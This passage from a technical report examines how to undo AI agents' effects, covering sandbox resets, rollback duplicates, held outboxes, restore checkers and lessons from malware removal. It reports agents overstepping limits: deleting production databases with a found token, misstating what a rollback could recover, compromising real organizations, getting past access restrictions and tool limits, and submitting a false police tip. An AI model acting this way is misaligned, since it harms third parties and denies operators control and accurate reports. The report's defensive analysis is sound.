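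An agent may also reach things outside the sandbox that its operator never meant to share. Resetting the sandbox doesn't change a password the agent found elsewhere or undo what the agent did with it.

### What an old image can bring back

An image without the agent's tool can still be unsafe because it is old. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005), explain that security practices usually assume a computer's history moves forward, so a repaired flaw stays repaired. A virtual machine's history is more like a tree, because someone can return to an earlier state and branch from it.

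Resetting a sandbox to an earlier image can undo security work. Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that a rollback may bring back repaired flaws, disabled accounts, old passwords, retired encryption keys and removed malware. Suppose the accounts department made its sandbox image in June and closed a former employee's account on the running machine in September. A reset on Friday would reopen that account unless a separate login system also controlled access.

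This makes it harder to choose an image. An old one certainly predates the invoice tool but lacks recent repairs, while a recent one copied from the agent's machine has the repairs but may also contain the tool. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggest scanning and repairing stored machines while they are switched off, and keeping account details, firewall rules and similar security data where a rollback can't affect them. The same separation lets an unwanted skill library survive a reset, but here it would keep the former employee's account closed.

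A machine restored from a snapshot that includes its memory can also reuse random numbers. Setting up encrypted connections requires unpredictable numbers, many of which are safe to use only once. If a program generates one before the snapshot and uses it afterwards, every machine started from that snapshot may use the same number.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this as a theoretical risk. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) demonstrated it in real software in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*. They loaded a web browser in a virtual machine, saved a full snapshot, and restored it before visiting each of two test servers. The browser should have chosen a new secret for each server, but Firefox sent both servers the same one in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. The secrets differed if someone had moved the mouse enough after the restore, because Firefox used mouse movements as a source of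 randomness.

Chrome on Linux had the same problem if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to both servers. Ristenpart and Yilek also showed that an attacker could recover the private signing key of an Apache web server that had restarted repeatedly from one snapshot. Security experts at the time recommended browsing in a virtual machine and resetting it to remove malware, but those resets could make some browsers reuse secrets.

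Those browser versions are long out of date, and their flaws don't seem to affect machines that start from a saved disk without saved memory. But the general problem lasted longer. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases where Linux's own random number generator produced identical output each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot.

Memory snapshots have since become attractive for starting machines quickly. Brooker and colleagues restored one in as little as four milliseconds. At that speed, a provider could start a new copy for every task instead of reusing a running machine, which would remove one source of leakage. However, all the copies would begin with the same memory, so programs in different copies might produce the same supposedly unique identifiers.

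For example, a payment request often has a unique number so that the payment service can ignore accidental repeats. If two copies of the accounts sandbox gave the same number to different payments, the service might treat the second as a repeat and not process it. Duplicate identifiers can also mislead an operator who is using logs to work out what an agent did.

Brooker and colleagues describe two operating-system repairs. One erases selected parts of the memory before the system saves a snapshot, so that a restored program has to get fresh random numbers. The other changes a number that programs can check to see whether someone has restored or copied the machine. Both work only with software that uses them, so an older program in the image could still repeat the same random numbers.

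*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) adds that copies restored from the same snapshot may have the same memory layout, which can help an attacker. It suggests making new snapshots periodically. Making them from an updated image would also help with old flaws, but a new snapshot of the agent's own machine could save the unwanted tool again.

### What NIST asks for

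The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes regular resets as control SI-14, "Non-persistence", in its catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). According to Cloudaware's *SI-14 Non-persistence*, an organization chooses certain components and services, starts them in a known state, and shuts them down at the end of each session, at regular intervals, or both.

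The main advantage of regular resets for containment is that nobody has to detect a problem first. NIST makes this point in its discussion of the control, which *SI-14 Non-persistence* reproduces. In the invoice case, nobody noticed the faulty tool until Friday. Resetting the sandbox and the library every night would have removed Monday's tool by Tuesday, along with every good tool the agent had written.

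NIST lets the organization set the schedule. In its discussion, it recommends refreshing often enough to stop attacks from spreading or having their intended effect, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. An hourly reset could interrupt a long accounting job, while a weekly one would have left the invoice tool running for days.

An optional addition, SI-14(1), requires the organization to get the software and data for a refresh from sources it has defined as trusted. myctrl.tools' *SI-14(1) Refresh From Trusted Sources* gives write-once, read-only media and selected offline storage as examples. An agent couldn't easily add its tool to either, but a trusted copy can still be out of date. Two more additions extend the control to information and network connections.

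Under the control, the organization decides whether an agent's skill library is one of the components to reset. The accounts department could follow the control for the sandbox alone, replacing it every night from a trusted image, and still keep the faulty tool indefinitely.

The control's original purpose also fits this problem only partly. According to Open Security Architecture's *SI-14 Non-persistence*, the control gives attackers too little time to exploit weaknesses in a system. A reset may force an outside attacker to break in again, but the department gives the accounts agent a new sandbox every morning and connects it to the same library.

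## What happens to effects that have already left the sandbox?

Rolling the agent back to Sunday, emptying its skill library and replacing its sandbox would still leave the 40 emails from the invoice case in other people's inboxes.

Researchers have described this difficulty since at least 1985, in work on distributed systems, where several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. They call it the output commit problem. Restoring a computer to a checkpoint returns it to its state before it sent its latest messages, but the recipients still have them. The system can also roll back recipients that are its own computers, but it can't roll back a bank or a person. Similarly, a cash machine restored to an earlier state can't take back the notes it has handed out.

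The classic answer is to hold each message to the outside world until the system has saved enough data to restore the state that produced it if the machine crashes. This works when the messages are correct and the only failure is a crash. In the invoice case, the messages were wrong, so a delay would have helped only if someone had used it to check them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have reversed the only two changes it made outside itself, which were to the account name and the other person's inbox.

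They also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are estimates because a language model judged the runs from their records. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which give an agent little opportunity to change anything outside the sandbox, so the share that a restore could fix may well be lower in office work.

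### Compensation

When nobody can take an effect back, someone can sometimes offset it with a new action, such as a refund for a wrong payment. This is compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method around it in 1987 for long-running database jobs, which they called sagas. The designer splits a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and writes a compensating step C for each one that may need it. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

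T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The job therefore either finishes or ends with all of its actions offset, but the end state may still differ from the starting state. For example, a customer who gets a refund has two new entries on their bank statement and may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrived.

Other people can also see and use each step's results before the compensation arrives. Suppose a supplier read in one of the 40 emails that the company had paid an invoice when it hadn't. The department can send a correction on Friday, but by then the supplier may have closed the invoice and shipped the next order on credit. Compensating for that takes a phone call and the supplier's cooperation, and no saga can automate either.

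An operator also needs to know which effects to compensate for. In a saga, this is known because the designer listed the steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released. If the invoice tool sent its emails from a script, the agent's log might show one command and no recipients.

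Disclosure is even harder to undo. If one of the emails included another supplier's bank details, the department could apologize, ask the recipient to delete the message and warn the other supplier. None of this would make the details secret again, because the recipient has already had the chance to read and copy them. Waghmare and Sufi put such messages in their irreversible class for this reason. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but there is no equivalent for a medical history or a home address.

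### When the restored agent acts again

A rollback can also cause more effects outside the sandbox. The restored agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual protection against repeated payments fails when an agent is restored. The unique reference number on a payment request prevents duplicates only if the retry is identical to the original request, and a restored agent writes the request anew. In the paper's example, an agent makes up a reference number, transfers $500 and then crashes. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a different number. The bank treats this as a new payment, so the recipient gets $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

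Even a model set to always pick its most probable output may not produce an identical request, because rounding in the graphics processors that run it can change the text from one run to the next.

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, using the open model Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten runs that went back to a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did.

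The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agent that never returns to a checkpoint has little reason to pay twice. A better control would have been a restored agent that reused the same reference number, supplied by software outside the model. The ten duplicate payments are also unsurprising, since the agent had to invent a random number each time. The experiment shows that a bank's ordinary duplicate check can miss a restored agent's retry, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens with real banks or other models.

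Rollback can also restore approvals that an agent has already used. In two out of two attempts, a restored agent reused a single-use approval when the server checked only the approval's signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

A review of public reports about 12 agent frameworks found problems with repeated or leftover effects in every one. Users of CrewAI reported that a team of agents ran twice and sent its emails again. Users of n8n, a tool for automating office work, reported repeated charges after retries. A LangGraph maintainer said that the rerunning of steps after a restore was architecturally difficult to fix. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

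These reports cover a wider range of faults than the bank experiment. In some, a tool ran twice after the user approved it, with no checkpoint involved. In Cursor, a coding tool, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. The survey is good evidence that repeated actions are a common bug, but not that all 12 frameworks would pay a bill twice after a rollback.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number or the time had changed, ACRFence would return the earlier result without sending anything. If the recipient or the amount had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not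 built ACRFence when they published. They acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes and that someone could try to fool it.

In the invoice case, if an operator rolls back the agent on Friday, Monday's invoices may look unprocessed to it again. The agent could then write to the same 40 people again in slightly different words. Before restarting the agent, the operator would have to mark those invoices as handled somewhere the rollback doesn't reach.

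### Holding effects back until the task is checked

The agent's software can delay effects that would be hard to undo once they left the sandbox. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task at a time. Many agent systems check each action separately, which misses harm that only appears when the actions are combined. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal, but together they may publish the key.

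Cordon runs each task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It handles the agent's actions in two ways:

- Changes to local files go into a separate copy of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes there, but the real files stay as they were.
- Messages, network requests and other outside actions go into an outbox, which holds them.

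Meanwhile, Cordon records which results the agent used to produce which others. When the task is ready to finish, it checks the whole chain. Chen and colleagues write the rule as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C combines the user's current intent, the authority the agent has been given, and the system's policy. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may complete a task only if the task passes the checks, its outside effects are still in the outbox, and its local changes are still reversible. Otherwise, Cordon discards the copy and cancels the messages.

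The test set had 45 risky tasks, one for each combination of five kinds of harm and nine types of existing defense. The harms included leaking a secret from earlier in the session, changing a sensitive file through an innocent-looking command, and deleting a large number of files. With no protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45 tasks. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as prompt filters, per-tool rules and sandbox policies, prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon prevented it in all 45.

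That result shows that Cordon's mechanism works on the problems it was built for, but the tests were limited. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, and they compared it with their own adaptations of other defenses, which may be weaker than the real products. All the runs used one agent and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

They separately tested undoing local work, on five scripted failures with three trials each. After each rollback, they checked whether the task could continue:

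| Method | Time for the rollback | Typical number of file differences left | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. The third removed those files but failed whenever the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon does more of its work beforehand, so the sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git.

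Holding effects back makes runs slower, mostly because the agent has to wait for approvals. On the risky tasks, the average run took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and always got it. Most people would need more than the extra 5.8 seconds to read a request properly, so the real delay is probably longer. On samples of two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

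This design has another advantage for agents that write their own tools. A new tool saved as a file would stay in the separate copy until the task passed, so canceling the task would discard the tool along with the prepared messages. Chen and colleagues didn't test this with a skill library.

Cordon can control only actions that go through it and that it can observe, so its guarantees don't cover a plugin with hidden side effects. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only keep a record to help with compensation. If the machine crashes during a send, Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, which avoids the duplicate payments described above. Some tasks also don't suit an outbox. For example, an agent that needs a supplier to answer its email can't finish while the email is on hold.

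A more serious limit is that the check can only stop problems it can detect. The invoice tool didn't leak or delete anything, the agent had permission to write to the supplier records, and the wrong pairings had the same form as correct ones. Cordon would quite possibly have held the 40 emails on Monday, found nothing wrong and sent them. To catch the mistake, the department would have needed a rule about invoices or a person to check some of the pairings before approving the task.

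### Checking a restore before it happens

A different approach is to let the effects go out, keep a record of them that the agent can't alter, and check every rollback against it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for this. It covers restoring a checkpoint, forking (splitting a run into alternatives) and merging (recombining the branches).

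Their example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint, and gets the school's approval for one purchase. It then chooses between two suppliers, L and R, authorizes the payment and authorizes the shipment. If r is the reservation, a the approval, p the payment and s the shipment, the school's rules allow only two complete sequences:

r a p(L) s  or  r a p(R) s

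Suppose the agent authorizes the payment to R, then goes back to the checkpoint to compare L. The restored workspace has no record of the school's approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for the same approval again or pay L as well.

After the restore, the record outside the agent still reads r a p(R). When the restored agent reaches the approval step, the system reuses the existing approval. Paying L would extend the record to r a p(R) p(L), which isn't the beginning of either permitted sequence, so the system refuses the payment. The method doesn't undo effects outside the agent, so the payment to R stands, but it prevents the restored agent from adding a second payment to L.

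To decide whether a restore, fork or merge is safe, the checker works as follows:

1. It lists every order in which the remaining steps could finish the task within the rules, given what the agent has already done.
2. It removes any order that could, partway through, make another outcome impossible when somebody still requires that outcome.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

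If no order survives, the checker rejects the change and returns a proof that there is no safe way to continue. Otherwise, the surviving orders are the complete set of safe ways.

The second step matters because two plans can each be safe alone and unsafe together. Zheng and colleagues describe a software release with a normal plan (approval y, then deployment x) and an emergency plan (deployment x, then report z). The rules allow the orders yx and xz but forbid xy. If the system lets the agent deploy first, the normal plan can finish only as xy, so the checker removes xz. The emergency plan then cannot finish, so the checker removes yx too. With nothing left, it rejects the combination.

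The agent also can't get a change accepted by quietly dropping an inconvenient outcome. If the school still requires both suppliers as options, a version of the task that keeps only L fails, even though every remaining step obeys the rules. The school has to agree to drop R.

For these decisions, the checker needs more than a log of past actions. It also has to know which outcomes are still required, which steps refer to the same real-world action, and which rules apply to a call already under way when the change happens. Zheng and colleagues prove that leaving out any of these leads to a wrong answer in some cases. For example, if a log lists every call and approval but doesn't link them, nobody can tell whether a restored request to approve purchase 42 repeats the old request or asks for a new purchase.

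The evidence for the method is mainly mathematical proof. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, has checked the core of the method, and the more general results have written proofs. The working checker passed all 19 tests written for it and took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds to approve changes with two to 128 possible outcomes. Checking time rises steeply when many steps can happen in any order, because the checker lists every possible order.

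The proofs depend on strict conditions. Every tool call has to pass through the trusted system, outside services have to confirm reliably what they have done, and someone has to register the possible calls, the rules and the required outcomes beforehand. The system rejects any call that doesn't match what was registered. A self-written tool can therefore combine registered actions in new ways, but it can't add a new kind of outside action. This helps containment but removes some of the reason for letting an agent write tools. The tests and timings cover only the checker, so they don't show how well the system would work with a live agent.

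As with Cordon, the answer is only as reliable as the rules. If the rules allow the agent to send one email per matched invoice, the checker can prevent a restored agent from sending a second one, but it can't detect that the first email was about the wrong invoice.

### What recovery has taken in practice

The following incidents show what people had to do after an agent changed something outside its sandbox, and how uncertain they were at first about what they could recover. None of the incidents is known to have been traced to a skill library, so they don't show how self-written tools fail.

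In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it wasn't supposed to change anything. The agent told him a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. An agent's statement about what can be undone is therefore poor evidence, even when the agent caused the damage.

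PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, had a harder recovery in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during routine work in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

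Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The latest copy stored elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent the next day helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people were arriving to pick up cars.

The database restored from the old backup had no record of companies that had signed up in the previous three months, but Stripe, the payment service, was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. *Safe to Resume?* describes this kind of mismatch, in which one part of a system returns to an earlier state and another doesn't.

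Railway eventually recovered the data, although Crane's viral first post might lead people to believe the loss was permanent. Accounts differ on whether the data was lost for good mainly because they date from different days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* says that Railway's first messages indicated the data was unrecoverable, while Crane's post says only that Railway couldn't give a yes or no after 30 hours. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back up "with all their data", and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the data was restored.

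PocketOS couldn't have predicted this recovery. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume in the same way and asked for help on Railway's support forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions made through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made by hand in the dashboard.

According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the interface can now also be undone for 48 hours. This would have reduced PocketOS's emergency to a brief interruption, as long as somebody noticed within two days. It also means that an operator who deletes a volume to get rid of a skill library leaves a recoverable copy for two days.

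In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the open internet during security tests and compromised three real organizations. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware, and that 15 systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. Removing the malware stopped further downloads but didn't undo what it had already done on those systems. An operator whose agent published a faulty tool would face the same problem, and might not know who had downloaded it.

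### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases, in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody had intended. The cases fall into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
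- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-reading tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency involved, and that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It has left out many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment.

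According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and the site never forwarded it to the police.

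The form did little harm because a spam filter caught it, not because of anything Anthropic did. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months, though 81 days had passed since the submission. If the tip had reached a detective, resetting the test environment wouldn't have withdrawn it. Somebody would have had to tell the police that it was false, and by then they might have spent weeks on it or questioned someone.

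The other groups would need different remedies. After an agent runs commands on someone else's server, the owner has to find out what changed, usually with the help of the agent's logs. Data that the agent shouldn't have reached is somewhat easier to handle, because the operator has the copies and can delete them from the sandbox and the transcripts, as long as the agent hasn't passed them on and nobody has trained a model on them.

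Anthropic told the agencies what had happened and said it was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, a test agent can't send a form to a real police department, but the tests also become less like the work agents do for customers.

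## What does malware removal show about undoing software?

Security teams were removing unwanted programs from computers long before agents began to write their own tools, and researchers have measured how well some of those removals work. Much of the difficulty comes from persistence, the ability of software to survive restarts, removal or reinstallation. A malicious program, or malware, persists if the cleanup misses a copy or if another program starts it again. The invoice tool also has some persistence because of the nightly job, although nobody planned it.

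The owner of an infected machine can clean it or rebuild it. Cleaning means finding and removing the malware while leaving everything else in place, as antivirus software does. Rebuilding means wiping the machine and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. Deleting a tool from a skill library is a kind of cleaning, and resetting a sandbox is a kind of rebuilding. Cleaning keeps the owner's work but fails if the search misses something. Rebuilding needs no search, but it destroys anything that isn't backed up and affects only the parts the owner rebuilds.

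Recent official advice favors rebuilding network equipment that an intruder has taken over. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), told owners of compromised Ivanti appliances to do a factory reset for "the highest level of confidence". In 2026, Cisco told owners of compromised firewalls to reimage them, which means reinstalling the device's software from scratch. But the best field data come from households, where most people did something simpler.

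### Malware that a restart removes

The Mirai malware infects internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers, often through a factory-set password that the owner never changed. It normally runs only in the device's memory, so restarting the device removes it. But restarting doesn't change the password, and other infected devices constantly scan for new targets, so the device can be infected again.

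In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) restarted seven devices infected with the Mirai malware in a laboratory. Afterwards, Mirai wasn't running on any of them, although one still had the malware's file in its permanent storage. The researchers then reconnected the devices to the internet and waited, repeating the test three times for each. Six caught Mirai again, with average times ranging from two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage device. The seventh, a camera, was still clean after 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

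Çetin and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with a European internet provider that could tell which of its customers had Mirai. The provider put some customers in quarantine, where they could reach only a few dozen websites and saw instructions for removing the infection. It emailed others, and told a third group nothing for two weeks. The researchers counted a customer as clean if signs of Mirai stopped within 14 days and didn't return for another 21.

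| What the provider did | Customers | Clean | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Emailing customers made no measurable difference. Three-quarters of the customers who weren't notified got rid of Mirai anyway, probably often because someone unplugged the device for another reason. On the provider's business network, where devices tend to stay on, only 58% of customers who weren't notified were free of Mirai after two weeks, and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

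Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers from an earlier round of quarantines for five months, and only five showed signs of Mirai again. This was surprising because, given the laboratory results, devices that had only been restarted should have been reinfected within an hour. Some customers had done more than restart their devices; of 60 who remembered reading a notice, 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password. But those steps can't explain why most customers who had not been informed also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

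An agent is roughly like the laboratory devices, because deleting the invoice tool doesn't change the model that wrote it. Based on the laboratory tests alone, an operator would expect the agent to write the tool again when the next batch of invoices arrives. That prediction calls for some caution, though, because reinfection in people's homes was much rarer than anyone could explain.

### Malware that a restart doesn't remove

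The QSnatch malware infects network storage devices made by QNAP, which people use to keep files at home or in a small office. It survives a restart because it is in the device's system files and scheduled tasks. It also prevents the device from installing updates.

Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, compared it with Mirai and with a mixture of Windows malware, using a year of records on 760 customers of a Dutch internet provider:

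| Malware | Customers | Mean infection | Median infection | Still infected after 180 days | Clean by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 107 | 19 days | 1 day | None | 100% |
| Windows malware | 425 | 36 days | 0 days | About 10% | 97% |
| QSnatch | 228 | 108 days | 76 days | About 30% | 91% |

A median of zero means that at least half of the Windows infections appeared on only one day.

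Interviews with 57 of the QSnatch customers suggest that most of the delay in these figures came from customers learning of the infection late, rather than from persistent malware being much harder to remove. None of them had done anything about the infection before the provider told them. The provider was changing computer systems that year, so some notices went out months late, more or less at random. Of the 51 customers with complete records, 24 removed QSnatch within two days of the first notice, including nine whose infections lasted between 31 and 241 days in all. Most of the other 27 needed between one and 18 reminders, in some cases because the messages were going to an inbox they rarely opened.

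Thirty-five of the 57 said the work took them an hour or less. QNAP's instructions ran to 84 actions, but the provider had cut these to nine steps. More than half of the people interviewed worked in IT, so other owners might well have found the work harder.

Mirai often disappears without anyone knowing it was there, because people unplug their devices. QSnatch, like a tool in a skill library, stays until somebody finds out about it. In the invoice case, the four days before anyone noticed the wrong payments may matter more than the time it takes to delete the tool.

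Official advice on QSnatch is to reset the infected device as well as remove the malware. CISA's *Potential Legacy Risk from Malware Targeting QNAP NAS Devices*, a joint alert with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that about 62,000 devices were infected in June 2020. It recommends scanning the device with QNAP's removal tool, then doing a full factory reset, then updating the firmware, the device's built-in software. It gives the same advice to owners who have already removed QSnatch, to prevent reinfection. Finland's cyber security center, NCSC-FI, agrees that a factory reset works, but warns that it destroys all the files on the device. It also tells owners to change every password and delete any account they don't recognize after the reset.

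The Dutch provider's nine steps didn't include a factory reset. Customers installed the new firmware by hand and ran the removal tool, and all the interviewed customers with usable records eventually stopped showing signs of infection. Cleaning therefore seems to have been enough for them, and they kept their files. But the provider could see only that a customer's address had dropped off a daily list of infected addresses, which is weaker evidence than inspecting the device.

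### Below the part that gets replaced

Some malware survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system because it isn't on the disk. A computer's startup firmware is on a separate memory chip on the motherboard and runs before the operating system. According to Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent*, malware called MoonBounce, first seen in 2021, was on that chip. The two remedies in TechRadar's *This dangerous malware can even survive a drive reformatting* are to rewrite the chip, which is complicated, or to replace the motherboard.

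*Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash* (Boutin and Vachon, 2018) described LoJax, an earlier example than MoonBounce. It was also stored in the SPI flash and could survive both reinstalling Windows and replacing the hard drive. The paper confirmed that someone had successfully installed it on at least one machine.

An agent in an ordinary container normally can't write to a motherboard chip, so its self-written tools are unlikely to end up in firmware. But a skill library on the host survives when the sandbox is replaced, much as the chip survives when the hard drive is replaced, and in both cases the surviving contents go into every replacement.

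A reset can also fail because of where the clean copy comes from. CISA (2024) warned that an intruder might keep full control of an Ivanti appliance even after a factory reset, and that intruders could deceive Ivanti's tool for checking the appliance's files. Ivanti disputed the first point, saying that the technique came from CISA's own laboratory, that nobody had seen it succeed on a customer's appliance, and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection. Investigators had seen a few real attempts to survive a factory reset, all of which had failed.

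That dispute leaves the 2024 warning as a possibility that CISA demonstrated in a laboratory. But Ivanti changed its advice for virtual appliances, which run as virtual machines. It told owners who hadn't yet reset theirs to install a new build instead, because factory resets "have not been consistently successful". CISA's 2025 advice also treats cloud and virtual appliances separately, telling owners to reset them from a clean image kept outside the device.

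A factory reset usually relies on software and a system copy already on the device, so an intruder with full control may be able to tamper with both. Reinstalling from an image stored elsewhere avoids that problem. An operator who asks an agent to delete its own tools, or runs a cleanup script inside the agent's sandbox, is likewise relying on the system being cleaned. It is safer to replace the sandbox from the host, using an image the agent could never write to.

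### Updates that left the intruder in place

A remedy can work on one part of a device and miss another. In September 2025, CISA warned US federal agencies in *ED 25-03* that intruders had altered the read-only memory of some Cisco firewalls, and that the changes survived restarts and updates. Agencies had to disconnect any compromised device from the network immediately, leave it switched on, and work with CISA to remove the intruder. They also had to retire models whose support was ending that month, even if they showed no sign of compromise.

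The models known to have been compromised lacked Secure Boot, a feature that checks the startup software before running it. Cisco said at the time that it had seen no successful attacks and no altered startup memory on models with Secure Boot, including its Firepower line.

That was out of date by April 2026, when Cisco announced that the same group had put an implant in the base operating system of Firepower and some other newer firewalls, where it survived the upgrade to the versions released in September. SecurityWeek reports that the implant, called Firestarter, was on at least one federal agency's device before September 25, 2025, and stayed there through the agency's cleanup. According to CISA, the intruders could get back into an infected device without using the original flaws again.

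The September update repaired those flaws, so it would have kept new intruders out, but it wasn't designed to remove something already inside. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent by correcting only the instruction that led it to write a bad tool. That might prevent the next bad tool, but the first would still be in the library.

Cisco told owners to reimage the firewall, install a repaired version, treat every setting on a compromised device as untrustworthy, and replace all passwords, certificates and keys. An intruder could have changed or copied any of the old settings, so restoring them would have been quicker but unsafe. An agent's equivalent settings include its standing instructions, permissions and scheduled jobs. An operator who rebuilds the sandbox and then copies these back from Friday's machine could restore the nightly invoice job.

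Cisco also found that unplugging the firewall removed the implant, while the firewall's own shutdown and restart commands did not. It advised against unplugging because a sudden loss of power can damage the disk. Unplugging probably worked because software on the device can't interfere with it, whereas a compromised system carries out its own shutdown and restart commands. The closest equivalent for a sandbox is to destroy it from the host, which is easy and harmless.

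Barracuda told customers to replace affected email security appliances rather than rebuild them. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that attackers had been exploiting a flaw in the appliances since October 2022, and that the company issued a patch on May 20, 2023. The instruction to replace them came on June 6 and applied "regardless of patch version level". A Singapore government notice, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023), repeated the instruction for compromised appliances but said owners of updated, uncompromised ones could check with the company. The FBI later called the patches ineffective and told customers to remove all of these appliances immediately, according to SoS-VO's *FBI: Unplug Exploited Barracuda ESG Appliances Now*.

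Replacing a device removes malware without anyone needing to know where in the device it was. An operator can do the equivalent for an agent by starting again with a new sandbox, an empty library, an empty memory and new passwords. This needs no new hardware, but the agent loses everything useful it had learned, whereas a replacement Barracuda appliance could do the same job as the old one from its first day.

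### What ordinary software leaves behind

Malware is an extreme case because somebody designed it to be hard to remove, but ordinary programs also leave things behind. When a user uninstalls an Android app, the phone deletes the app's own files, but other parts of the system may still hold related data, such as saved login details. Each of those parts has to delete the data it holds.

In *Life after App Uninstallation*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2016) found that uninstalled apps left data throughout the system, and that in 12 cases this data created a security weakness. For example, an attacker could steal a user's account credentials, read another app's private data or gain extra privileges. Google acknowledged the findings and began working on fixes.

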